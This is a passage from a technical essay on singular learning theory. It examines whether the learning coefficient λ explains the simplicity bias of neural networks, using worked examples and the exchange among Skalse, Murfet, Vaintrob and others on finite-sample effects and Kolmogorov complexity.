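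The direction of the switch is more convincing than its exact location. At n = 600, the difference in λ contributes 1.5 log 600 ≈ 9.6 to the log odds, several times as much as the prior term. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that λ and the loss mostly determine where a switch happens, but that the constants can still shift it significantly. The same caution appears in *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning programs from examples. A wrong program with a small λ can be favored at small to moderate n, but constants and terms of order log log n can also affect which program is favored.

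### When a minimum is only nearly flat

λ depends on what happens at arbitrarily small tolerances, so a tiny change to the loss can alter it completely. The two wells in the earlier example are local approximations to the curve K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ around w = −1 and w = 1. We can raise the right-hand well by an amount C, so that it fits slightly worse, by changing the curve to

K(w) = (w + 1)²((w − 1 − h)⁴ − k)

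and choosing h and k so that w = 1 is still a minimum and K(1) = C. For C = 0.1 this requires h ≈ 0.184 and k ≈ −0.024.

The second derivative at w = 1 is now about 1.5 instead of zero, so at small enough tolerances the well is a quadratic bowl with λ = 1/2, the same as the left-hand well. Since the left-hand well also has the lower loss, the short formula would favour it at every sample size. But when we integrate the posterior numerically with a uniform prior, the right-hand well has the higher posterior probability until n is about 17.

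This is because the right-hand well is still much wider. The second derivative is about 45.6 at the left-hand minimum and 1.48 at the right-hand one, so the Laplace approximation gives the right-hand well an advantage of ½ log(45.6/1.48) ≈ 1.71 in log odds. Its worse fit lowers its log odds by 0.1 per example, which cancels the advantage at n ≈ 17. There is an energy–entropy tradeoff here, but it comes from a constant term, not from a difference in λ.

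The λ we would measure also depends on the tolerance ε. Between tolerances of 1 and 0.1, the width of the right-hand well shrinks roughly as ε^0.29, close to its exponent of 1/4 before the change. Between 0.01 and 0.001, the exponent is about 0.53, close to the strict value of 1/2. If we measured at a coarse tolerance, we would therefore mistake the solution for a degenerate one.

Vaintrob turns this into a general objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Researchers often describe a network by an idealised solution with exact symmetries or exact zeros. If the real solution deviates even slightly from it, the asymptotic theorem no longer applies to the idealised version. Loss functions with exact degeneracy beyond a few built-in symmetries form a measure-zero subset of all possible loss functions, so a random perturbation would almost surely destroy this extra degeneracy.

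This goes too far for ReLU networks, whose losses are not arbitrary functions. The three extra flat directions of the 5-gon exist because a ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias outputs exactly zero, and a small change in the data would not alter that. This kind of degeneracy is robust, unlike degeneracy that depends on a matrix having singular values of exactly zero or on two features being exactly equivalent. (The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions.) We should expect a trained network to have some directions that are exactly flat, some that are nearly flat and some that are curved.

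### Many weights

The problem is worse in high dimensions, because small errors in each direction add up. Vaintrob argues that the asymptotic formula's errors at finite n can then be very large, and that in the worst case, guaranteeing its accuracy could require a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of weights. He concedes that this is weak evidence on its own, since many approximations work far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest.

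A simple example shows how the formula can fail without anything exotic happening. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights with a standard normal prior, and its excess loss is ½ Σ wᵢ²/i, so the curvature falls gradually from 1 in the first direction to 1/1,000 in the last. This is a regular model with λ = 500. The part of the free energy that comes from volume is exactly ½ Σ log(1 + n/i). If we differentiate it with respect to log n, we get the effective coefficient of log n at each sample size, ½ Σ n/(n + i):

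| Examples n | Effective coefficient of log n |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23 |
| 100 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 346 |
| 10,000 | 477 |
| 100,000 | 498 |

Direction i contributes little to the volume term until n approaches i, because with less data the prior constrains weight i more tightly than the examples do. The effective learning coefficient is 120 with 100 examples and gets close to 500 only when there are many more examples than weights. Until then, the volume term grows much faster than a fixed multiple of log n. The tradeoff between fit and volume still holds, but λ poorly predicts the volume at these sample sizes.

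Vaintrob claims that something similar happens when a network represents a weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones. In trained networks, he says, most of a matrix's singular values roughly follow a power law, i^(−α), with α around 0.3 to 0.5. To apply singular learning theory, one would have to pick a cutoff, treat the singular values below it as zero and assume those above it are large. But a power law has no gap at which to put the cutoff. He reports that the resulting prediction gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. He omits most of the mathematics, so his exact claim is hard to check, but the table shows that a gradual spread of curvatures can cause this kind of failure.

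His other example is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a prime. He cites work that used mean-field theory, an approximation from physics that treats each neuron as an independent draw from a common distribution. Experiments confirmed the theory's predictions. In that regime, he says, the leading term of the free energy is proportional to the number of neurons and does not come from the neighbourhood of any singular solution. Its coefficient is not a rational number, whereas λ always is.

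However, high dimension alone does not make λ unmeasurable. Lau and colleagues estimated λ in deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear step, and their estimates agreed with the values known from theory for networks with up to 100 million weights. But they generated the training labels from a target network of the same kind, so the true function was exactly representable, and the problem of approximate degeneracy that Vaintrob is worried about did not arise.

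### Fewer examples than weights

The classifier of Zhang and colleagues had more weights than examples, which is the case where generalisation is puzzling. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, points out that classical theory already explains why a well-behaved learner generalises with unlimited data. The difficulty is to explain generalisation when the data are few relative to what the network can express. A theorem that fixes the network and lets n grow without limit therefore applies most clearly to the case that classical theory already explains. In the discussion under the post, Murfet agreed that it was still unsettled whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate in practice.

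The population loss L and the training loss L_n have different learning coefficients. The standard λ describes L, but the posterior depends on L_n. *From Global to Local* (2025), which tests methods for sampling posteriors, states that λ still controls how the posterior concentrates when n is large. But when n is smaller than the number of weights, the two losses can have completely different shapes.

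Linear regression with 1,000 weights and 100 examples shows how the learning coefficient λ can differ between the population loss and the training loss. If the inputs vary independently in all 1,000 directions, the population loss curves upward in all of them from its minimum, and λ = 500. The training loss depends on only 100 combinations of the weights and is flat in the other 900 directions, so its learning coefficient is 50. In those 900 directions, the posterior is the same as the prior. The population value of 500 would describe the posterior with far more data, but is of little use for describing this one.

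The same reasoning applies to a nonlinear network with one output and squared loss. Near any setting of the weights that fits all n examples exactly, the training loss is a sum of n squares, one per example. If the examples constrain the weights independently, the learning coefficient of L_n is n/2 whatever function the network computes. A network that has memorised a thousand mislabelled images could then have the same coefficient as one that has learned the real pattern from a thousand correctly labelled images. We can't use the population λ to distinguish them either, because a memorising solution usually isn't a minimum of L and so has no λ.

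The coefficient of L_n can still distinguish between solutions only when a simple solution effectively uses fewer than n weights. The examples then cannot all constrain that solution independently, so its coefficient falls below n/2. This shifts the posterior towards the simple solution, and the effect grows as the temperature falls. Otherwise, any preference between solutions that fit the training data perfectly must come from the constants, which include how wide each valley is and how much of the prior it covers.

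Noise is another reason to doubt the asymptotic formula here. In a regular model with d weights, fitting the noise lowers the average training loss by about d/(2n). With 33 weights per example, this would be 16.5, yet guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. A singular model may have far fewer than d effective weights, so this doesn't prove that the formula fails for a real network. But we can't assume the noise is a small correction just because Watanabe proved that it becomes one as n grows.

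### Networks with corners

Corners in ReLU units can make the loss non-analytic, but the population loss averages over many inputs, which smooths out many of the corners. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues found that the loss is analytic at many of the relevant solutions, though not at the 4-gons. The 4-gon lies where several regions with different formulas for the loss meet, and Chen and colleagues list four candidate values of λ for it, from 4 to 5.5.

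Skalse does not think ReLU units are much of a problem by themselves, because analytic functions can approximate them closely. He is concerned about combining this approximation with the limit of infinite data. In particular, he doubts that the posterior will concentrate where valleys of perfect solutions cross, and he gives a two-weight example in which it would not.

We can see the issue by comparing two losses on the square from −1 to 1. Both w₁²w₂² and min(w₁², w₂²) are zero along the two axes and nowhere else, but only the first is analytic. Consider the weights whose loss is within ε of zero, and ask what share of them lies in the small central square from −0.1 to 0.1:

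| Tolerance ε | w₁²w₂² | min(w₁², w₂²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 18% | 10% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 55% | 10% |
| 10⁻¹² | 69% | 10% |

For the analytic loss, the share eventually approaches 100% because the loss is especially flat around the crossing. For the other loss, it stays at about 10%, the fraction of the axes that lies inside the central square. Slightly smoothing the corners of this other loss might give the crossing an advantage, but only at tolerances small enough for the smoothing to matter.

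Even with the analytic loss, the tolerance must fall to around 10⁻⁸ before the crossing holds half the volume. Since the tolerance that matters in a model this small is about 1/n, this would take roughly a hundred million examples. So, at least for solutions that differ only in multiplicity, Skalse's doubt is justified at ordinary sample sizes even when the loss meets the theorem's assumptions.

### Measuring the volume directly

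A defender can reply that these objections don't affect the tradeoff itself. The posterior mass of a region is an integral over its weights at every n, so wide regions that fit well always have an advantage over narrow ones. We need the limit only to summarise the volume by a single number, λ. Instead, we could measure how the volume changes at the tolerance that matters for the actual dataset. One commenter on Skalse's post takes this view and suggests that realistic sample sizes are large enough for approximate singularities to show up in measurements.

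The usual estimator of λ already works at a finite scale. Lau and colleagues use Watanabe's temperature, β = 1/log n, but sample only near a trained solution w*. They do this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added random noise, and a spring of strength γ that pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss. If the loss in some direction is ½ax², that direction contributes

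½ · nβa / (nβa + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ when nβa is much larger than γ, and close to zero when it is much smaller. With 50,000 examples nβ is about 4,600, so if γ = 1, a curvature of 0.01 counts almost fully and a curvature of 0.00001 hardly counts at all. The estimator treats nearly flat directions as flat, as a measurement at a finite scale should, but the result depends on γ.

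This dependence can be severe. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a similar method on a language model, restricted to a small set of directions in weight space. It combined estimates at three temperatures to reduce finite-temperature error, but the spring was so strong relative to the curvatures that the absolute estimate could not distinguish an ordinary minimum from a degenerate one. In such cases the estimate is not a reliable value of λ, though comparisons between directions may still be informative.

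*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates volume directly rather than through the exponent. It measures how much of the weight space near the trained network has a cost below a fixed cutoff. The cost can be the KL divergence, which measures how far a network's output probabilities are from the trained network's, so the trained network need not be at a minimum of the loss. The volume estimate is closer to what we need when n is limited, because it includes the constant factors as well as the exponent.

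The drawback is that volume at a fixed tolerance depends on the coordinates we choose for the weights. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, but it can change the volume at any particular ε. This doesn't matter for predicting a posterior, since the prior already specifies how to measure volume. But if we use volume to measure simplicity, two people could describe the same network in different coordinates and disagree about how simple it is.

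Lau and colleagues also discuss the learning capacity, a finite-n version of the learning coefficient that Chen, Chang and Chaudhari proposed in 2023. It levels off at very small and very large n, with a sharp transition in between. If this pattern is common, a value measured on a large dataset could be misleading for small ones, much as in the model with 1,000 weights.

Vaintrob is enthusiastic about many of these measurements. He mentions his work with Nina Panickssery, in which the estimated λ tracked the description length of the learned algorithm in networks doing modular addition. But he objects to treating such results as confirmation of the asymptotic theory. He would rather call the quantity a heat capacity, which in physics measures how a system's energy responds to temperature and requires no singularities. This seems logically right to me, because an estimate can be useful at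 finite n without equalling the exponent in Watanabe's theorem.

*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) looked for switches like the toy model's in network posteriors on several datasets and found no evidence of a phase transition. If two solutions with different losses both hold a good share of the posterior, a histogram of the samples' total loss should have two peaks. The method blurs differences of less than a few units of total loss, but the gap between the toy model's 5-gon and 6-gon at their switch is about 13 units, or between 6 and 7 with the factor of one half, so the method should detect a switch of that size. However, the two peaks appear only near the critical sample size, so a negative result at one n does not rule out a switch at another. It is still unknown whether such transitions occur in ordinary networks trained on real data.

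## Is a low learning coefficient the same as low Kolmogorov complexity?

Even if the posterior favours degenerate solutions at realistic sample sizes, this explains simplicity bias only if those solutions implement simple functions. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023), Skalse argues that the theory gives no reason to expect this. λ depends on how a model encodes functions in its weights, so one can build a model in which the complicated functions are the degenerate ones. His example doesn't quite work as described but is easy to repair, and Murfet accepted the general point. He and Skalse mostly disagreed about how much this point matters.

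### A learner that prefers x⁴ to 1

Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. The model has more weights than it needs and its loss is analytic, so singular learning theory applies.

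Skalse gives the model one training example, x = 1 and y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it perfectly. Intuitively, the constant 1 is the best guess. But Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because its weights can change in more directions without changing the function. If so, the learner is biased towards a complicated function and should generalise badly. He adds that the same would happen with 500,000 weights and 50,000 data points.

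Some comments quote a version of the post with the products in reverse order, so the constant is a single weight and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five weights. Responding to that version, Murfet wasn't sure which of two functions had the lower λ. We can settle the question with the free energy formula.

Suppose that the outputs have Gaussian noise and that x takes at least five different values, enough to determine all five coefficients. The excess loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. No two coefficients share a weight, so the integral for Z_n splits into a product of five integrals, and their free energies add. The values of λ therefore add, and so do the values of m − 1.

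If a coefficient's target value is 1, the weights that produce it form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically on either side. This contributes λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If the target value is 0 and the coefficient is a product of k weights, the loss is (w₁w₂…w_k)². By Watanabe's recipe, this also has λ = 1/2, but m = k because all k weights can be zero at once.

So every coefficient contributes 1/2 whatever its target value, and every polynomial has λ = 5/2. This is what an ordinary quartic with five weights would have. Only the multiplicities differ:

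| Coefficient of | Number of weights | m − 1 when the target is x⁴ | m − 1 when the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x³ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 6 |

The function x⁴ has m = 11 and the constant 1 has m = 7, so x⁴ has more volume at small tolerances. If the products are in reverse order, the multiplicities swap and the constant, the simpler function, has more volume.

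The mistake about λ seems to come from how Skalse counts directions. He writes that a network with ten weights has an effective dimension of 9 in a one-dimensional valley and 8 where two such valleys cross. But for the loss w₁²w₂², whose valleys cross at the origin, λ is 1/2 both at the crossing and elsewhere on the axes. A crossing of this kind increases the multiplicity m but does not change λ.

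It is unclear how much a difference in the multiplicity m matters. In his 2024 interview with Murfet, Filan pointed out that log log n is so small that the constant terms could easily outweigh it. Murfet agreed that the constants might matter but said the log log n term was tricky because m can itself be large. He recalled that the mathematician Aoyagi had found that m rises and falls by increasing amounts as layers are added to deep linear networks.

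Both points apply to the polynomial learner. At a million examples, the difference in m alone would favour x⁴ by a factor of (log n)⁴, or about 36,000. The constants reduce this advantage to a factor of about 120 if the prior is uniform between −2 and 2 for each weight. This factor is the prior probability that all five coefficients are within 0.001 of those of x⁴, divided by the corresponding probability for the constant 1. (The tolerance is 0.001 because the squared error should be about 1/n.)

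### What chooses between the functions?

λ has even less to do with the choice on the data that Skalse actually gives the model. With one training example, the training loss is the square of f(1) − 1, which depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Around each of the five candidate functions, the weights that fit form a smooth surface, so the training loss has a learning coefficient of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 1 everywhere. These values can't favour x⁴ over 1 or the reverse.

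The prior volume can favor x⁴ over the constant 1. With the same uniform prior, a product of five weights is within 0.1 of zero about 32% of the time, but within 0.1 of one less than 2% of the time. The prior probability of being within 0.1 of x⁴ in every coefficient is therefore about 17 times that of being equally close to the constant 1. One training example that both functions fit leaves this ratio roughly unchanged.

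Skalse is therefore right that this learner is biased towards x⁴. But the bias comes from the prior and the parameter–function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. This supports his broader argument that the prior and the map determine which functions a Bayesian learner prefers, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

### An example where λ itself differs

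A smaller model, which does not come from the 2023 exchange, shows that λ really can rank functions the wrong way round. It has two weights, a and u:

f(x) = a + (1 + u³)x⁴

The constant 1 corresponds to a = 1 and u = −1. Near u = −1, a small change in u changes the coefficient of x⁴ by about three times as much, so the loss is quadratic in both weights. Each weight contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, so λ = 1.

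The function x⁴ corresponds to a = 0 and u = 0. Changing u from 0 to 0.1 changes the coefficient by only 0.001. The loss in this direction is proportional to u⁶, so u contributes 1/6 to λ instead of 1/2, and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

The constant 1 is now a regular solution and x⁴ is a degenerate one. By Watanabe's λ/n result, the expected excess error after a thousand examples is about 0.00067 if the true function is x⁴ and 0.001 if it is 1. This learner therefore needs more data to learn the constant than x⁴ to the same accuracy.

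If we instead write f(x) = (1 + u³) + ax⁴, the model can express the same functions as before, but now 1 has λ = 2/3 and x⁴ has λ = 1. In the comments under his post, Skalse calls it a "type error" to describe a function as having a low λ, because the same function can have a high λ in one model and a low λ in another.

λ depends on the data as well. Suppose that x is always 1 or −1. Then x⁴ is always 1, and the model's output depends only on a + u³. The loss has a single curved direction, and λ is 1/2 for both functions. Zach Furman describes it as an often neglected point that a network has no λ of its own, only one for a given distribution of data. He adds that a model can still be degenerate regardless of the data, in the sense that its map from weights to functions is not locally one-to-one.

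The two functions have different values of λ only on data that can distinguish them, and at most one of them fits such data perfectly. The example therefore shows that the learner handles one true function more efficiently than another, but not that λ determines which of two functions it favors when both fit the same data equally well.

### Isn't Kolmogorov complexity relative too?

One commenter replied to Skalse that Kolmogorov complexity has the same defect, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. On this view, a network architecture plays the role of the machine. Building in extra symmetries can shift the complexities, but only the differences in complexity between functions within one architecture matter.

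Switching universal machines changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every function, so two functions whose complexities differ by much more than that keep their order. The analogy with λ fails here, because changing the encoding can reverse even a large gap in λ. For example, we can encode each coefficient of a polynomial with N coefficients as 1 + u³, with a separate weight u for each. The polynomial whose coefficients are all 1 then has λ = N/6, and the zero polynomial has λ = N/2. If we use u³ instead, the two values swap. Each encoding takes only a line of code to describe, yet switching between them reverses a gap of N/3, and N can be as large as we like.

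This doesn't contradict the proof by Lau and colleagues that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, because converting one of these encodings into the other requires a cube root, which isn't smooth at zero. But since λ depends on the encoding, "simple according to λ" doesn't have a consistent meaning across models the way "simple according to K" does.

The commenter conjectured that a looser relation holds between the values of λ in different model classes. Skalse answered that the relation as stated would be trivially true, because λ has a minimum and a maximum within each class. A useful version would have to restrict the encodings to ones like those real networks use.

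### Murfet's reply: the cost of refinement

In the comments under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet agreed that one can set up a learning machine in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ. He did not defend λ as a measure of K. He replied that λ measures the complexity of representing a distribution with the weights of a particular model, and was never meant as a property of the distribution alone.

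He describes K as an absolute measure, the information needed to specify a machine on the tape of a universal computer. λ is a relative measure, the information needed per data point to refine weights that are already almost right. Suppose we know weights whose excess loss is below 1/n and want to get it below 1/(n+1). By the volume law, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks by a factor of about (1 + 1/n)^λ. The logarithm of this factor is about λ/n, the same quantity as the excess error in Watanabe's theorem. So a low λ means that each improvement in accuracy requires little extra information about the weights.

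In the two-weight model, halving the excess loss takes two-thirds of a bit near x⁴ and one bit near the constant 1. These numbers don't include the bits needed to find the right neighbourhood. K includes the whole description of a function, which is one reason the two measures can disagree.

Murfet thought Skalse was interpreting the λ log n term as a preference for solutions in large regions of weight space. He pointed out that a region's total prior volume affects only the constant term in its free energy. Skalse replied that he did think of λ as a kind of flatness, but a local one. Murfet is right about the formula, but the constant term determines the outcome in the polynomial learner, the case Skalse cares about, because n is small there.

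Another commenter suggested dropping K if it differs from λ, since a theory of deep learning should use λ if networks learn functions that are simple according to λ. Skalse answered that networks do typically learn functions with low K, since otherwise they wouldn't generalise. When Murfet questioned this link between generalisation and low K, Skalse explained that he was assuming the functions behind real-world data are more likely to have low K than high K. He acknowledged that mathematics can't establish this assumption about the world. He also said he had used K loosely, as a stand-in for whatever makes a prior good.

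### Two questions about generalisation

The most useful part of the exchange is a distinction Murfet drew between two questions that people tend to run together:

1. How can a model with more weights than it seems to need generalise at all, when classical criteria such as the Bayesian information criterion penalise every weight?
2. Why do neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well on the kinds of data we actually have?

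Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question. The penalty is λ log n instead of (d/2) log n, and λ can be far below d/2. For example, the polynomial learner has 15 weights but is penalized for only five. He listed the remaining gaps as the limit of infinite data, the relation between Bayesian error and ordinary test error, and technical conditions such as relatively finite variance.

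Murfet conceded that the theory is far from answering the second question. Any answer must draw on results specific to neural networks, and the theory had few of them. He mentioned older results on λ for networks with tanh activations, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's then forthcoming work on deep linear networks, in which λ stays bounded no matter how many layers are added. He said researchers don't understand what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

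Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and later added a note to the post directing readers to Murfet's comment. He doesn't find the first question very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable model, so the number of weights in a model would matter little.

Simplicity bias raises the second question. Skalse argues that we can't answer it with the theory's generalisation theorem, because the theorem guarantees good performance only relative to the prior already implicit in the model. This guarantee is useful only if we also believe that the prior suits the problems we will face. For example, the polynomial learner's expected excess error is about 2.5/n whether the truth is a constant or a complicated quartic, so to leading order we can't use the theorem to predict which truths the learner will pick up from a few examples.

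Murfet still thinks the theory makes progress on the second question by breaking it into parts. Consider the expected loss of a single setting of the weights drawn at random from the posterior. (He told Filan that this is closer to what engineers mean by test error than the loss of the averaged predictions.) For large n, it is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach, and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit varies across the posterior. To explain why networks generalise well on natural data, one would then have to explain why all three quantities are low on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction is relevant and not trivial, but thought that studying the parameter–function map would get closer to a solution.

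Skalse pointed to two popular introductions to explain why so many people thought the theory had already answered the second question. One, by Carroll, was titled *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. The other used a chain of double arrows to link complex singularities to fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation. Murfet defended both in context, but he had met people who believed the second question was solved, and he called this part of the criticism fair. Carroll replied that his body text was more careful than his title. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that Skalse's post could begin by setting out the gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently establishes.

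Murfet had also defended Carroll's title, arguing that neural networks obey Occam's razor if this means obeying the free energy formula. Skalse asked whether his polynomial learner would then obey Occam's razor too. It would, so Occam's razor in this sense is compatible with a strong preference for x⁴ over 1.

### Vaintrob's defence of λ

Vaintrob, who later criticised how people apply the theory to large networks, defended λ here. He agreed that the theorem is relative to the model but didn't see this as an objection. He compared it to the law that light follows a locally fastest route through a medium, which is informative even though the fastest route need not be the simplest. He argued that we should likewise interpret λ relative to the loss landscape, where it makes predictions that experiments sometimes confirm, as in his work with Panickssery.

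He also doubted that K matters much for how a network learns, because learning operates on weights. Skalse's own account of generalisation starts from how many weight settings compute each function, and Vaintrob thought that following this idea through would lead to λ, or to a finite-precision version of it.

The qualification about finite precision is essential because every function in the polynomial learner has the same λ, but x⁴ occupies much more volume than the constant function 1. Vaintrob's argument is a good reason to study volumes in weight space, but it doesn't show that the functions with the most volume are simple. Skalse made a similar point in reply, saying that without assumptions about the parameter–function map, one can't infer from the shape of the loss landscape how a model will generalise.

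### Do the two go together in real networks?

Carroll thought the polynomial example was pathological and that λ and K are reasonably well correlated in practice, though he said he didn't know enough about K to say much more. His evidence was a small network in which the posterior preferred a solution with one active unit to a solution with two. Skalse agreed with both points. He thinks low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks, and objects only to the idea that the mathematics of singular learning theory establishes this.

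A plausible reason for the correlation is that a neural network gains extra symmetries when it computes a simple function. The commenter who compared architectures to universal machines noted this difference from the polynomial learner, whose symmetries are much the same throughout its weight space. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces, and each unit in its hidden layer can add a bend. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and its position can then change without affecting the function until it reaches the next bend.

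We can put numbers on this. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the network compute a straight line c₀ + c₁x plus ten terms of the form a·ReLU(x − b), where b is the position of a bend and a is its strength. The network has 22 weights. Each bend that the function needs fixes both a and b, which adds 1 to λ. A spare unit can have its bend beyond x = 1, where it outputs zero on all the data and both its weights are free, so it adds nothing. The straight line underneath also adds 1. Around such a solution, a function with j bends therefore has λ = 1 + j:

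| Function | λ |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 |
| One bend | 2 |
| Five bends | 6 |
| Ten bends | 11 |

With ten bends, the network has no spare units, and λ reaches its maximum of d/2. In this example, a low λ goes with a function that is simple in an obvious sense, without an encoding specially chosen to make it so.

A different commenter made a similar argument for networks in general: if a narrow network generated the data, a wider network that fits the data has spare units, and so has a lower λ than one without spare units. Skalse asked whether this just assumes that the network's bias matches our expectations about the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks better match the processes that generate real data. This assumption is weaker than building the bias in by hand, but it is still about the world, much like Skalse's assumption about K.

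The number of bends also differs from K. A few lines of code can draw a zigzag with 1,023 evenly spaced bends, while a program for an irregular curve with 500 bends at random positions has to list hundreds of positions. But in an ordinary ReLU network with one wide enough hidden layer, the zigzag has λ = 1,024 and the irregular curve has λ = 501, so λ and K rank the two functions in opposite orders.

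A deeper network, however, can produce the zigzag by folding the interval in half ten times, which takes fewer than 100 weights. Since λ is at most half the number of weights, the zigzag's λ in that network is below 50.

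## What kind of simplicity does the learning coefficient measure?

If λ and K can rank functions in opposite orders, λ must measure something other than program length. In the simplest cases, where the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, 2λ equals the number of quadratic directions, which is an effective parameter count. The 5-gon, for example, has 18 weights but only 14 effective parameters.

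This count fails when the loss is flatter than a quadratic. The loss w⁴ has 2λ = 1/2, so its single weight counts as half a parameter, and Watanabe's network with three weights has 2λ = 3/2. A weight counts as less than a full parameter if we can specify it more coarsely than a quadratic loss would allow. So λ depends on both how many weights the solution uses and how precisely each must be specified.

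### Programs that tolerate misreadings

*Programs as Singularities* studies this tolerance in Turing machines, which are simple model computers that follow a table of rules. A universal Turing machine takes another machine's table as its program and imitates that machine. In the paper's version, each time the universal machine uses an entry in the table, it independently has some probability, specific to that entry, of reading a wrong one instead. These probabilities act as weights. An ordinary program, which is never misread, is one point in the continuous space they form, and so has a λ.

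The program has to answer a yes-or-no question about its input within a fixed number of steps. The paper mixes a little random guessing into both the true answers and the predictions, so that no answer has probability zero. The excess loss is then the average squared probability of a wrong answer, up to constant factors.

Suppose the machine misreads a single entry with small probability r. If one misreading makes the answer wrong, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to r and the loss is proportional to r², so the entry contributes 1/2 to λ. If the program still answers correctly after up to s misreadings, a wrong answer requires at least s + 1, so its probability is at most of order r^(s+1) and the loss is at most of order r^(2s+2). The entry then contributes at most 1/(2s+2) to λ. A rougher version of the argument gives a bound of 1/(s+2).

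| Misreadings tolerated (s) | Rough bound, 1/(s+2) | Sharper bound, 1/(2s+2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/8 |

A longer program can therefore have a lower λ than a shorter one. Suppose a program has 100 entries, each with one possible misreading, and any single misreading spoils the answer on some input. Then λ = 50. Now add 20 entries that make the program run three times and take a majority vote. One misreading of the original entries can spoil only one of the three runs, so those entries now contribute at most 1/4 each to λ. The 20 new entries may have no protection, so we count them at 1/2 each, which gives λ ≤ 25 + 10 = 35. If the same 20 entries can make the program run seven times, it tolerates three misreadings of the original entries. Those entries then contribute at most 1/8 each, and λ ≤ 12.5 + 10 = 22.5. The longer program takes seven times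 as long to run, which λ doesn't measure.

The saving depends on reusing the same entries. If we instead store three separate copies of the program and take a majority vote, there are 300 entries, each contributing 1/4 to λ. λ is then 75 before counting the voting code, already higher than with no error correction.

*Programs as Singularities* proves a version of the sharper bound for many entries at once. If only a chosen set of d misreadings can occur, and the program corrects any C of them, then λ ≤ d/(2(C+1)). The set has to be restricted because no later step can correct a misreading that changes the final answer. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish that adding error correction lowers λ when every entry can be misread. According to the paper, whether it does depends on the noise model.

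It also works through a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The machine's table allows 30 misreadings, and 24 of them never change the answer if they occur alone when the machine runs for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. The theorem gives λ ≤ 6 for those 24. Counting the other six at 1/2 each gives λ ≤ 9 for the whole machine, compared with 15 if all 30 counted 1/2 each.

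The paper reports that the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions, but λ is greater than 2. Moving along two of the flat directions would give a misreading a negative probability, so those directions add no volume to the space of possible programs. The six misreadings that can spoil an answer alone still add 1/2 each to λ, which puts it between 3 and 9.

The main theorem of *Programs as Singularities* is more general. It expresses every coefficient in the Taylor series of the squared error probability in terms of counts of the misreading patterns that produce wrong answers. Even when two programs compute the same function, they can have different counts and therefore different values of λ. With enough data, the posterior then favours the one with the lower λ.

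### Is robustness a kind of simplicity?

Vaintrob stressed that learning operates on weights, so one could argue that the relevant kind of simplicity is robustness to changes in the weights. A solution that requires thousands of weights to be exactly right takes up very little of the weight space, even if a short program can describe it. If learning finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, it will rarely find such a solution.

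But the 100-entry program and its 120-entry version compute the same function, so preferring the 120-entry version means choosing between implementations of one function. Robustness helps explain simplicity bias only if simple functions tend to have more robust implementations.

Unused code gives one reason to expect this. Suppose every program must fill a tape of N bits, but one program uses only the first ℓ. The remaining bits can take any values, so the program has 2^(N−ℓ) equivalent versions. A program ten bits shorter has 1,024 times as many. Short programs therefore take up more of the space even if nobody builds in a preference for them. *Programs as Singularities* adds that unused bits often make a solution more degenerate, so short programs will often have a low λ as well. But error correction also lowers λ, even though it makes programs longer.

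Another objection is that robustness depends on where errors can enter. *Programs as Singularities* describes a universal machine with a built-in look-up table that lets it skip part of a program and return the answer directly, so errors in the skipped part would have no effect. Unlike K, λ has no theorem that limits the effect of changing the universal machine, and the paper says it is unclear what one could hope to prove. The problem is smaller within a single network architecture, because the architecture fixes which weights can vary.

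It is also unknown whether neural network training favours error correction. A possible example is the "backup heads" in transformer language models, which are components that take over when researchers disable another component with a similar function. However, training could produce backup heads for other reasons.

### Describing data with a shared network

The minimum description length principle links λ to compression more directly. Under this principle, a model is better if it allows a shorter description of the data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends the principle to singular models.

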